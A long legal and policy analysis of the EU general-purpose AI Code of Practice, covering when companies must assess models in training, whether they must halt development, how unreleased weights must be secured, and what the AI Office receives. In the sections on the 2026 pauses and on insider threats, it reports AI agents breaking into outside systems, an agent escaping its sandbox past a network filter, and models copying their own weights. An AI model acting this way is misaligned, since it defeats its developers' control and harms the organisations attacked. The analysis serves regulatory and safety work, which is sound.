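| During training | Regular milestones, such as every four-fold increase in effective compute | Milestones set in advance, such as every two- to four-fold increase | Milestones set before training starts, by compute, development stage or test scores | Trigger points set in the Framework, with no figures |
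| Before internal use | No separate step | Assessment, fully documented in a Model Report | Wider access given as an example of a milestone | User access given as an example of a trigger point |
| After release | At least every six months, or on a major change | The same, and for internal use as well | Flexible triggers in place of a fixed six-month cycle | On a material change, and every six months for the most capable models |

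The compute figures were only examples, so dropping them changed less than it may seem. Companies could have chosen a different interval under any of the drafts, so the earlier texts would not have created a uniform schedule across the industry either.

The rules on internal use changed more. Under the second draft, a signatory would have had to assess a model before deploying it "internally or externally", have its evidence reviewed and written up, and reassess the model at least every six months while staff were using it. One proposed performance indicator was to repeat all the evaluations relevant to the highest risk tier every six months, and half of those relevant to lower tiers. The third draft had no equivalent step before internal use. In their summary of changes, the drafters said they had removed overlap with other commitments and avoided unnecessary work, but they gave no specific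 reason for this omission.

Under the third draft, a company would have had to ask at each milestone whether its model could foreseeably reach a tier with inadequate safeguards by the next one. If so, it would have had to put adequate safeguards in place first. The drafters also wanted automated benchmarks that could detect a jump in capability quickly enough to pause training. The final text no longer requires companies to look ahead at fixed points, but they must still act when they foresee that the risks will soon be unacceptable.

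The third draft dropped the fixed six-month cycle, but the final text restores it only for a signatory's most capable models on the market. The cycle does not cover models that the company has never released.

### Models that are similarly safe to earlier ones

Appendix 2 reduces the work when a new model is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". To qualify as a reference, a model must either have been on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025 or have passed a full assessment, with its Model Report delivered to the AI Office. The company must also know the model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

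For each risk, a new model then counts as similarly safe or safer if it meets three conditions. First, the company must foresee no materially different way for the risk to arise. Second, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially increase the risk. Third, the company must know of no difference between the models, for instance in design or safeguards, that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater. Where the company is unsure, it must allow a wide enough safety margin.

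If a model passes the comparison with a reference model for a given risk, the company does not need outside evaluators for that risk. If it passes for every risk the company has identified, the company is also exempt from the six-monthly update. The company must still identify the risks and run the benchmarks. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

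This reduction helps mainly with smaller or cheaper models and does little for the most capable models in training, which matter most for safety. A company's next flagship will normally score higher than the last one, so it will not qualify. A company also cannot use an unreleased research model as the reference, however thoroughly tested, unless the AI Office has received a Model Report on it.

The final rule is broader than the drafters' first version. In the third draft, only a model that the company had derived directly from the safer one, for example by fine-tuning or compressing it, could qualify. The drafters warned that an overly broad definition of similar models could "open a big loop-hole" and asked for critical comments. The final text drops the requirement of direct derivation, so a model from a separate training run can qualify based on its benchmark scores and the company's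 own knowledge of it. The rule therefore relies heavily on lightweight benchmarks, but the safety margin and the two other tests limit the damage if those benchmarks miss something.

### How much of this companies already did

Existing practice matters legally as well as practically, because the chapter defines "best practice" by what providers of these models accept and expects signatories to reach at least the state of the art. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety section of the third draft with safety frameworks, model cards (documents released alongside models) and other material already published by over a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. For each measure in the draft, it collects relevant passages from this material.

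Stelling and colleagues found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures. This is decent evidence that the drafters did not invent the duties from nothing, and it weakens the claim that the code as a whole is foreign to how the industry works. It is weaker evidence of what companies do, because a passage can be relevant to a measure without meeting it, and a company can publish a promise that it does not keep. Stelling and colleagues do not claim that any company complied.

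The paper is dated 11 July 2025, a day after the final code came out, but it compares practice with the third draft. This probably makes little difference to its conclusion about the timing of assessments, because the final text is mostly looser than the draft. A company that already tested at the third draft's milestones would have little to change.

### A worked example

The invented company from the earlier example starts its run of 5×10^25 operations on 1 March 2027 and plans an EU release on 4 October. Its Framework contains three trigger points: when training compute reaches 2.5×10^25 operations, when reinforcement learning (a later training stage in which the model is rewarded for good results) ends, and before all its engineers get access to the model with the ability to run code. At each point the company runs several automated tests, including 200 hacking tasks.

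Under the Framework, a model reaches the company's next cyber risk tier when it solves half of these tasks. If it scores above 35%, the company runs a deeper test, and if it reaches the tier on that test, the company runs a full assessment. These figures are also invented.

On 20 April, after 50 days of training, the model solves 24 of the 200 tasks, or 12%. The company records the result and continues training, and does not have to report it to anyone outside.

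Reinforcement learning ends on 16 July, and the model now solves 82 tasks, or 41%. The model has not reached the company's tier, but the company's Framework requires more thorough testing. Over the following week, testers give the model better tools, allow it several attempts at each task and use a version that does not refuse harmful requests. The model then solves 112 tasks, or 56%, so the company has to carry out a full assessment.

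The company arranged outside evaluators in the spring, so they and the internal team can start on Monday 26 July. Their twenty business days of testing end on 20 August, ten days before the engineers are due to get access. The company can then use the full results to decide on that access and any extra safeguards. If it had started looking for evaluators only on 26 July, a four-week public call would have closed on 20 August and the outside testing would have run until 17 September.

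On 30 August the company reaches its third trigger point and runs the automated tests again, this time with code access switched on. It does not have to repeat the August work before the October release if that work is still appropriate. Further training in September could make the cyber results out of date, and the company would then have to redo at least the cyber part of the work.

Suppose the model had solved only 60 tasks (30%) in July. No deeper test would have followed, even if better tools would have raised the score above 50%. The engineers would have started using the model on 30 August after one more automated test. The outside evaluators could have started as late as Monday 6 September, a week after the engineers, and still had their 20 business days before the release.

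In either version, the AI Office might not learn of these results until it receives the Model Report in October. Doing a full assessment in the middle of development does not require the company to report at that point, although the AI Office could ask for the company's records earlier.

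## Must a company stop developing a model whose risks are too high?

Under Measure 4.2 of the chapter, signatories will "only proceed with the development", release or use of a model if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Taken literally, this means a company that finds the risks too high has to stop, even in the middle of training. The promise is weaker in practice because each company decides what counts as acceptable and the responses listed in the measure do not include halting training.

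### How a company decides what is acceptable

A signatory sets out its acceptance criteria, including its risk tiers, in its Framework. For risks other than the four that the chapter specifies, it may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. Under Measure 4.1, the tiers for a risk must include at least one that the model has not reached.

A company must have at least one tier that its model has not reached, so it cannot keep a scale whose top tier the model has passed. No tier has to be a final limit, because the company can add another above it. Reaching a tier also does not by itself make a risk unacceptable. The Framework must describe the safeguards that the company would need at each tier, and with those in place the company can judge the risk acceptable. The company must justify that judgment for each risk and for the overall risk.

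The judgement must include a safety margin, but the chapter gives no figure for it. The company must allow for the model improving after the assessment, for tests that failed to show its full abilities, and for safeguards that users or the model might get around.

In the invented example, the company's next cyber tier begins when the model solves half of 200 hacking tasks. Suppose its past tests underestimated performance by up to 8 percentage points, and it expects the remaining training to add another 5 points to the model's score. A 13-point margin would be reasonable, and the company would treat the model as having reached the tier at 37%, or 74 tasks. The margin corrects for measurement errors but does little about a tier that is too lenient. A competitor could set its own tier at 80% of the same tasks, apply the same margin, and not have to act until its model reached 67%.

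ALLAI, which contributed to the drafting, argues in its *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) that commercial companies should not decide which risks to society are acceptable. It also holds that all systemic risks are inherently unacceptable, which goes further than the AI Act, since the Act does not require providers to eliminate these risks. The objection to companies setting their own limits is harder to answer. ALLAI wants a company that releases a model despite a systemic risk to show how the model benefits the public, which the chapter does not require.

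CSET acknowledges that providers decide how much risk to accept, but argues that setting criteria in advance prevents them from changing that limit just before a release. This argument is partly right. CSET also cites assessments that found almost no companies in the industry had defined acceptable-risk thresholds, so written criteria are an improvement.

However, Measure 1.3 allows a signatory to update its Framework and does not rule out looser criteria. The company must record how and why it changed the text, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. It could therefore loosen a risk tier on Monday, release the model on Wednesday and hand over the new Framework the following Monday. The company would struggle to defend such a change as appropriate, but the AI Office would probably first learn of it from the Model Report, on the day the model went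 on the market.

In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that the AI Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, but that the definitions it enforces come partly from the companies. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would show companies' choices without dictating them. This would make it easier to spot the company with the 80% tier, but the AI Office would still need grounds for calling that tier inappropriate.

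### What Measure 4.2 requires

Measure 4.2 requires a company to act if the risks are unacceptable or if it can reasonably foresee that they soon will be. The second condition matters more during training. In the example, the model's score on the automated test rose from 12% in April to 41% in July, so the company could foresee a score of 50% before measuring one.

The company must then take appropriate measures to make the risks acceptable, and keep them so, "prior to proceeding". In particular, it will:

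- hold back the release, restrict access, or withdraw or recall the model, as necessary
- add safety or security mitigations
- identify, analyse and judge the risks again

The first of these measures concerns only the market, and a company can carry out the other two while training continues. The words "in particular" leave room for other measures, and acting "prior to proceeding" seems to require holding something back. Still, the drafters named several ways to limit a release but none to limit a training run, although in the third draft they wanted benchmarks fast enough to allow a pause in training.

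CSET summarises Commitment 4 as a rule about release, whereas ALLAI's summary includes the decision whether to continue development. The text supports ALLAI's reading, because both Commitment 4 and Measure 4.2 list development separately from release and use.

### A training run already under way

It is less clear what "proceeding with development" means once a training run has started. If every further day of training counts, the company must halt the run as soon as it finds the risks unacceptable. But many safeguards require further training, such as fine-tuning a model to refuse dangerous requests, so a ban on all development would block one of the remedies that Measure 4.2 requires. Taken literally, the wording would also prevent a company from starting its first run, because it would not yet have a model whose risks it could judge acceptable.

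Proceeding could instead mean passing a decision point, such as starting reinforcement learning or committing more computing power. The Model Report must describe how the company decided to proceed with development, which suggests that the drafters had identifiable decisions in mind. But under this reading, a company that scheduled no decision points during a long training run would never have to stop it.

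The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) concerns a different part of the chapter, Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for risk, but its method is useful here too. It interprets the text by its ordinary meaning, context and purpose, and takes account of the general EU law principles of proportionality and *effet utile* (reading a provision so that it has practical effect).

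*Effet utile* supports some duty to stop, because the word "development" would add little to Measure 4.2 if a company never had to hold back any development. Proportionality counts against halting a whole training run when a narrower step would reduce the risk enough. Together, these principles suggest that a company must stop the parts of development it cannot carry out at acceptable risk, and may resume them once it has adequate safeguards.

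On this interpretation, a model's risks can be too high for release and still acceptable for further training. A model on an isolated cluster, with no tools or internet access, can do less harm than the same model after release. The "and/or" between development, release and use in Measure 4.2 supports separate decisions for each. However, Measure 4.1 sets a single test for the risks from "the model", a term that normally includes versions with few or no safeguards. A company relying on isolation would therefore need good evidence that it works, particularly against loss of control, which can happen before release.

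In the invented example, the full assessment ends on 20 August 2027. Suppose the company concludes that the cyber risk is unacceptable with its current safeguards. Its engineers are due to get the model with code access on 30 August, more training is planned for September, and release is set for 4 October.

The company would have to postpone the engineers' access until it had better safeguards. It could continue training the model to refuse harmful requests. It could also go ahead with the September training if the model stayed isolated and the company had reason to believe its safeguards would be adequate for any new abilities. If that training involved hacking practice on machines connected to the internet, the company would have to change or stop it.

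The October release would depend on another round of assessment. If the cyber tests again took 20 business days, they would have to start by 6 September, leaving two weeks to put the new safeguards in place.

### Which safeguards belong to development

Measure 5.1 gives eight examples of safety mitigations under Commitment 5 without assigning them to stages, but most have a natural place.

| Example in Measure 5.1 | Where it mainly applies |
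|---|---|
| Filtering and cleaning training data | Before and during training |
| Changing the model's behaviour, such as training it to refuse requests | Development, usually after pre-training |
| Techniques that give quantitative guarantees about behaviour | Development |
| Making the model's reasoning transparent, or stopping it from subverting other safeguards | Development and any later use |
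| Monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs | Any use, inside or outside the company |
| Staging access, for example by starting with vetted users | Release |
| Giving other parties tools to reduce the risks | Release and afterwards |
| Making networks of AI agents safer, for example with model identification | Mostly after release |

A company has limited options once a training run is under way. If a dangerous ability appears on day 50 of a 100-day run, the company can filter the data for the remaining 50 days, but it may have to start again to remove what the model has already learned. Work to change the model's behaviour usually comes after pre-training. During pre-training, isolation and security may therefore be the only quick ways to reduce the risk without pausing.

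Safeguards must also withstand attempts to defeat them, given how the company plans to release the model. A model that will be free to download needs protection against people who retrain it to remove its safeguards. Monitoring may matter more for a model that only employees can use.

Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos as an example of staged access. Anthropic gave only vetted partners access to the model to reduce misuse, particularly in cybercrime, and to give defenders time to adapt. Staged access reduces the risk from outside users, but not the risks that arise while the company trains and tests the model.

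### Companies' own rules on stopping

Some signatories have had their own rules for when to stop development. Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's report that month, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

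The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels of dangerous capability. A model at the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. The framework is clearer than Measure 4.2 about when development itself becomes a problem, though it covers fewer risks. It may change, since Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules.

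Anthropic's condition about competitors resembles what the AI Office calls a marginal-risk clause. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, these clauses apply when a provider considers changing its safety approach because competitors are deploying capable but potentially unsafe models. The AI Office discussed them on 17 July 2026 with the Signatory Taskforce, which it chairs and which the signatories set up to apply the code consistently. The AI Office stressed that companies should use the clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

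A second account, CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, describes the provider as "advancing model capabilities" in response to competitors, which would include development as well as release. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* also reports that a provider must document which competing model it is responding to and that the AI Office can reject the evidence. These details are less certain because neither CADE account includes them. None of the three accounts mentions Anthropic.

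The chapter gives little support to marginal-risk clauses. Measure 4.1 concerns the risks from the company's own model, which do not fall because a competitor is careless. Appendix 2 allows a company to rely on a comparison with another model only if that model is safe. Commitment 6 exempts a model from the security duties if a more capable one is free to download, but the drafters wrote no such exception into Commitment 4.

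A company could reply that the chapter asks it to estimate the probability and severity of harm, and that another dangerous model adds little to either if a similar one is already on sale. This argument has some merit for release but much less for development, because a model that escapes its developer's control during training can cause new harm regardless of what competitors have released.

A signatory can probably drop a pledge to pause and still keep Commitment 4, since the commitment does not require a separate promise to pause, and a company's public policy need not be the same document as its Framework. But dropping the pledge does not allow the company to go on with a model that it has judged too dangerous. If Anthropic reached that judgement while it lacked a significant lead, its policy would no longer require a pause, but Measure 4.2 would still require it to hold back. The company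 could avoid the conflict by loosening its acceptance criteria, but it would then have to justify the looser criteria to the AI Office by explaining how they still ensured acceptable risk.

A company could also leave the code. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that a signatory may withdraw its signature at any time. Article 55 of the AI Act would still apply, but it contains no rule on when to stop development.

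### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in the summer of 2026 after their AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests. Reuters reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls.

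On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

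The widest pause came in late September. OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent in it got past a network filter on 20 September. It said it would also pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools, the Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Separately, it decided to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September.

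These pauses weaken the argument that a developer cannot reasonably stop mid-development. They also look much like what the narrower duty described above would require. The companies paused work they thought they could not do safely, mostly training and testing in which models could act on other systems, and made resuming at least some of it conditional on better controls.

The pauses are weaker evidence that Measure 4.2 works. Most of them followed incidents, while the measure requires a company to act as soon as it can foresee that the risks will become unacceptable. The companies cited security failures and, in Astra's case, OpenAI's own capability levels, and the code is not among the reported reasons. OpenAI had considered the code by then, because *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported on 31 July that the company had set out how its safety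 work matched the code. There is no sign that the Commission asked for any of the pauses, though it could have done so privately.

GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds limited visibility into how providers escalate and respond to new findings on biological risk, both before and after deployment. The same probably applies to decisions to pause training for other reasons. But signatories must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and mitigation and share this information with the AI Office on request. The AI Office could therefore ask OpenAI and Anthropic whether they had judged the risks unacceptable under Commitment 4 before they paused, and why they resumed.

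## How must unreleased models be protected from theft, leaks and sabotage?

Commitment 6 is the part of the chapter that applies most clearly to unreleased models. A signatory commits to adequate cybersecurity for its models and their physical infrastructure throughout the model lifecycle, so that the risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release stay acceptable. The commitment lasts until the company makes the model's parameters (weights) publicly available for download or securely deletes them.

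Launching a product does not end the duty to protect the model's parameters. A company that sells a model through a website or an app keeps the parameters on its own servers, so the measures for "unreleased model parameters" in Appendix 4 cover a chatbot with millions of users as well as a prototype. Whether the chapter covers a prototype that the company never intends to release is disputed.

The main limit on the commitment is an exemption for any model less capable than one the public can already download. The exemption matters most at the start and end of a model's life.

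### Which attackers the company must plan for

Measure 6.1 requires each signatory to define a "Security Goal" that specifies the attackers its protections are meant to stop. These must include at least non-state outsiders, insiders and any other attackers the company expects. The company must also consider what it expects its models to be able to do, so it cannot base the goal only on its current model while it trains a much stronger one.

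Samwald and colleagues define the outsiders as roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on the operation. They already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks, but no access to the target. If such a group worked for six months, it would have less than EUR 17,000 per person per month for all expenses, including pay and software. That is a serious criminal operation, but far smaller than one a large intelligence agency could mount.

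The definition of insider threats includes disgruntled employees, senior managers and industrial spies who have got themselves hired, as well as accidental leaks. It also includes hostile operations by AI models that have access to sensitive resources, such as a model that copies its own weights out of the company. A signatory must therefore protect the model it is training and also treat it as a possible attacker.

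The chapter does not explicitly mention state hackers. They fall under "other expected threat actors", which leaves each company to say whether it expects them.

### What Appendix 4 requires

Each item in Appendix 4 gives an objective and at least one measure for meeting it. Appendix 4.1 covers ordinary corporate security, such as multi-factor authentication, email filtering and regular software updates. The rest of Appendix 4 is more specific to AI developers.

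Appendix 4.2 sets rules for protecting a model's parameters. Suppose the invented company from the earlier sections saves a copy of its model every day of its 100-day training run and stores each one in two places. By the end it has 200 copies, and it needs a secure internal register of every device and location that holds one. If an engineer tries to move a copy to a laptop the company does not manage, the system must raise an alert. The company must encrypt copies whenever it transfers them, and in storage as appropriate, with at least 256-bit security, and keep the keys on a dedicated security chip. It may decrypt copies only for legitimate use, and only into memory that does not retain data.

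This kind of encryption does not protect a model while it runs, because the processor needs the decrypted numbers. For this stage, the appendix lists confidential computing, in which the hardware isolates the data it is processing and can prove that it is running in a protected environment. The company must also restrict data centre access to staff who need it, and regularly inspect the sites for unauthorised people or devices.

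Appendix 4.3 covers the software researchers use to work with the model. The company must explicitly authorise each person and program with access to the parameters, and check the list at least every six months. It must also review the software for flaws and limit how many people can access the parameters without a hardened interface.

One method it gives for hardening an interface is to limit the output rate, which works because models are large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief could copy it in a little over two hours over an unrestricted connection of one gigabit per second, but would need 1,000 days through an interface limited to one gigabyte a day.

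Appendix 4.4 covers insiders. Its measures for people are background checks on employees and contractors who have or might obtain access to the parameters, and training in how to recognise and report a threat. Appendix 3 keeps the background-check requirement when a company gives access to outside evaluators, so a company should allow time for the checks when it plans its pre-release tests.

For AI models, the main listed measure is a sandbox, a closed environment in which a model can run code without reaching other systems. Sandboxes can fail. The OpenAI agent that got past a network filter in September 2026 had escaped its restricted environment, as a model would need to do before copying its weights elsewhere.

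The only listed measure against sabotage requires the company to check its training data for signs of tampering. Someone could also plant a hidden weakness in a model by changing the training code or the program that scores the model's answers. The objective covers sabotage of "model training and use" in general, and Appendix 4 is only a minimum, so a company that lets AI agents edit its training code would probably need to check those edits too.

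Appendix 4.5 is about finding out whether the rest works. It lists:

- frequent exercises in which testers try to break in
- rewards for members of the public who find flaws in systems that face the internet
- periodic tests of staff integrity
- secure channels through which outsiders can report problems
- monitoring software on all networks and devices, with a security team to respond to its alerts

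The code also lists regular reviews by independent outside experts as an objective, but only "if internal expertise is inadequate". A company with a strong security team could conclude that it needs no outside review. The rule for safety testing is stricter, since a signatory can do without outside evaluators only in two defined cases. The difference is hard to justify, because a company is poorly placed to judge whether its own experts are adequate.

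### Phasing in and departing from the measures

A signatory may introduce the measures in stages as its model becomes more capable, but its Security Goal must cover the ten-person group and insiders from the start. Companies have good reason to build most of the protections early, because attackers who get into a training cluster in its first week can wait there until the model is worth stealing.

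Companies may also replace a listed measure with another, for example because of how their computer systems are built. The replacement must achieve the same objective, and the company must explain how in its Model Report. Suppose half of the invented company's chips do not support confidential computing. It could put those chips on a separate network, allow them to run only software approved by its security team, and argue that this prevents unauthorised access during use equally well.

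Some measures, including confidential computing, apply only "as appropriate". The company might therefore argue that leaving it out does not depart from the list and needs no explanation. That argument would be weaker for a model with dangerous capabilities.

The AI Office receives the company's explanation for a departure only with the Model Report, by the time of release. Before that, the Framework gives the AI Office an outline of the security measures the company plans for each risk tier, and the AI Office can ask for more detail. If the model is never released, the company may never have to justify a departure unless the AI Office asks.

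### How the required level compares with RAND's

The Model Report must also describe how far the company's protections align with international standards or other guidance. The chapter's example is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for the American research organisation RAND by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. It identifies 38 ways to steal a model's weights, estimates which kinds of attackers could carry out each one, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each should stop.

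According to *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, SL1 on the RAND scale protects only against amateurs, SL3 is meant to stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and SL5 is for a company that is a priority target for state hackers. The chapter's minimum is closest to SL3, because it covers well-equipped criminal groups and insiders. But the chapter does not require signatories to reach any RAND level, and a company that meets every item in Appendix 4 might still fall short of what Nevo and colleagues recommend for SL3.

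It is unclear which level signatories meet. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk said that none of the leading developers had stated its level publicly, and estimated that most were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, while a few might have begun on SL4. This is one person's guess and may be out of date. If it is still about right, some signatories have only recently reached the chapter's minimum, or have not quite reached it. The AI Office should be able to find out, because the comparison with outside guidance belongs in the Model Report, but the public may not be able to, because a company can remove details that would weaken its security from any summary it publishes.

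A company that expects attacks by states has a harder problem, because its Security Goal must include them and its protections must be designed to stop them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes SL5 as the level at which a company could plausibly thwart the top-priority operations of the world's most capable hackers. This draft standard appeared only in May 2026. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to reach that level in the United States, which suggests that he did not think any company could simply buy it.

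A signatory that names the strongest states in its goal may therefore be promising protection it cannot deliver, while leaving them out makes the goal easier to meet. This gives companies a reason to name fewer attackers than they expect. The AI Office could reduce this incentive by accepting a goal that includes these states from a company that admits its security still falls short. It could also compare the goal with what the company tells governments and investors about espionage.

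### What a million euros buys

The sum in the chapter's definition is fixed, but AI is making attacks cheaper. Nevo expects AI models to strengthen attackers with fewer resources. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, includes an example in its list of findings, *Open-weight models*. Its researchers reported on 29 October 2026 that GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases. The developers had published the fixes, but users had not yet received them. Each attack cost roughly $1,000, about a thousandth of the budget in the chapter's definition.

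Breaking into the browser on an employee's computer would not by itself give an attacker a model's weights, but it could be a first step toward stealing them. The finding also shows a weakness in regular updates, one of the ordinary measures in Appendix 4.1, because they do not help against an attack that exists before the update arrives. A company that relied on installing updates promptly would need other protections as well.

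The chapter's wording partly allows for this. Its definition covers operations "roughly comparable" to ten professionals, so three people who do the work of ten using AI should count. The company must also consider the capabilities of its own models, which may include hacking. The budget limit is less flexible, but a company that expects better-funded criminals must include them as "other expected threat actors".

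### Secrets other than the weights

Appendix 4 barely covers the knowledge that goes into a model, such as a more efficient training method. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* explains that this knowledge is hard to protect because it is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and someone can pass some of it on in a short conversation. The report lists 44 ways to steal it and proposes a second set of five security levels.

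A stolen training method could help a rival or a criminal group build a dangerous model, but the thief would still need data and a great deal of computing power. Stolen weights can be used almost at once, so it is reasonable that the drafters gave them priority. A company could argue that Commitment 6 does not cover training methods at all, because it protects "models and their physical infrastructure". General measures such as access controls and monitoring would still incidentally protect some knowledge of these methods.

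### The exemption for models weaker than an open one

A model is exempt from all of Commitment 6 if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. The exemption makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free. It also fits the drafters' view, in a statement reproduced among the *AI Act Documents*, that systemic risk is tied to the most advanced capabilities.

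This reasoning is weaker for sabotage, because a tampered model can do harm inside a company, for example by writing insecure code, even if a stronger model is available elsewhere. Yet the exemption also removes the measures against insiders and tampered data.

On the first day of training, a model can do almost nothing, so it is weaker than the best open models and therefore exempt. The commitment covers the "entire model lifecycle", but read literally, it starts to apply only when the new model becomes more capable than every model the public can download.

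Suppose the best open model solves 30% of the invented company's 200 hacking tasks, and that the other capabilities follow the same pattern. The company's model solved 12% in April 2027 and 41% in July. The company ran no tests in between, so it would not know when its model overtook the open one.

A model that has finished pre-training but not the later stages may score badly only because nobody has yet trained it to use what it has learned. A thief could steal it, do the remaining training, which usually costs much less than pre-training, and end up with a model stronger than any open one. A full assessment would require the company to draw out the model's full abilities, but the exemption contains no such rule. The chapter's rule of interpretation supports judging the model by what a capable thief could make of it, and many unfinished models would then not be exempt.

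Article 55 of the AI Act has no such exemption, so a signatory that relied on the chapter's exemption could in principle still breach the Act.

### How soon an older model could drop out

When a model's protection can end depends on how far open models are behind closed ones. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. In October 2025 it had estimated a gap of about three months.

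Later figures vary with the model and the skill. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days between an open model's release and that of the first closed model on sale with the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, was 175 days behind. Only the strongest open model matters for the exemption, because one is enough to trigger it.

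Open models are further behind in hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates that gap for GLM-5.3, the top open model on Epoch's cyber index in October 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 trailed by four to seven months, and earlier open models by six to ten.

Suppose a company finishes a research model on 1 January 2027 that is exactly as capable as the best closed model on sale that day. If the gaps stay the same, an open model would catch up with it on roughly these dates:

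| Estimate | Gap | Open model catches up |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, overall, for Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days | 6 March 2027 |
| Epoch AI, overall average | 4 months | 1 May 2027 |
| AISI, hacking | 4 to 7 months | May to August 2027 |
| Barry, hacking | 6 to 7 months | July to August 2027 |

The company could stop applying Commitment 6 once an open model moved ahead of its own, perhaps only two to seven months after it finished training. These estimates compare open models with closed ones already on sale, and Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If the research model were three months ahead of anything on the market, it would probably stay covered for about three months longer. A model already three months behind the market could lose coverage within weeks or immediately.

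### No test for the comparison

The chapter does not specify how to decide that one model is inferior to another. It sets no benchmark or margin of error and assigns no one to check the result. A company can also rely on the exemption without first telling the AI Office. Appendix 2 has stricter rules for deciding whether a model is as safe as an earlier one, requiring suitable benchmarks and a safety margin.

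The choice of test can decide whether a model is exempt. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, revised its main index so that 60% of it rests on private test questions or answers. The gap between the best closed and open models widened from 3 points to 12. Under the old version, a closed model 5 points behind the leader would have been inferior to the best open model and so exempt. If it stayed 5 points behind the leader on the new version, it would be 7 points ahead of the best open model and fully covered.

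Even a single test can leave doubt about which model is more capable. On Epoch AI's index, the open model Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6 (confidence range 148.4 to 159.3) and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scores 149.7 (147.0 to 156.5). OpenAI could have argued from these scores that GPT-5.1 became exempt about five months after its release, but the ranges overlap so much that GPT-5.1 could easily be the more capable model.

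An average score can also hide a dangerous strength. A research model trained mainly on biology might be worse than an open model at almost everything but better at designing a pathogen. The text refers to "capabilities" but does not specify whether all of them must be inferior. Requiring the model to be weaker in every capability relevant to a systemic risk would reduce risk more. On that reading, the slower estimates for hacking matter more than the overall ones, and a model with one unusual strength might never qualify.

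Read literally, the glossary also narrows the exemption. It defines "model" as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, and broadens the term only where "AI" comes before it. The exemption uses "model" without "AI", so the open model must itself pose systemic risk. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 used 5.8×10^24 operations in training and DeepSeek-V3.2 used 4.2×10^24, both below the threshold of 10^25. Unless such a model qualified in some other way, such as by designation, it would not count, however good it was.

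The wording and the rule of interpretation both favour the narrower reading, although a company could fairly argue that it doesn't fit the exemption's purpose, since a thief does not care how much computing power went into a free model. A company that wants to relax its security would be safer testing its model against an open one clearly above the threshold, on each dangerous capability, and keeping a record of the results. It cannot recover a stolen copy if the comparison later proves wrong.

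## What must the AI Office be told before release, and what can it enforce?

A signatory has to tell the AI Office little about a particular model before the day of its release. The main exception is a serious incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, which the company has to report within days. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand more information and to fine companies that refuse. The Commission's first difficult case concerns models that broke into other organisations' systems while their developers were testing them.

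### What reaches the AI Office, and when

Samwald and colleagues spread the reporting duties over several commitments. Together with the notification under Article 52 of the Act, they produce roughly this sequence:

| What the AI Office receives | When |
|---|---|
| Notice that a model will cross the 10^25 threshold | Within two weeks of the company knowing |
| The Framework, and each update to it | Within five business days of the company confirming it |
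| Reports on serious incidents | First report 2 to 15 days after the company learns that its model was involved |
| The Model Report | By the time of release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
| Updated Model Reports | Within five business days of the company confirming the update, and at least every six months for its most capable released models |
| Detailed records | When the AI Office asks for them |

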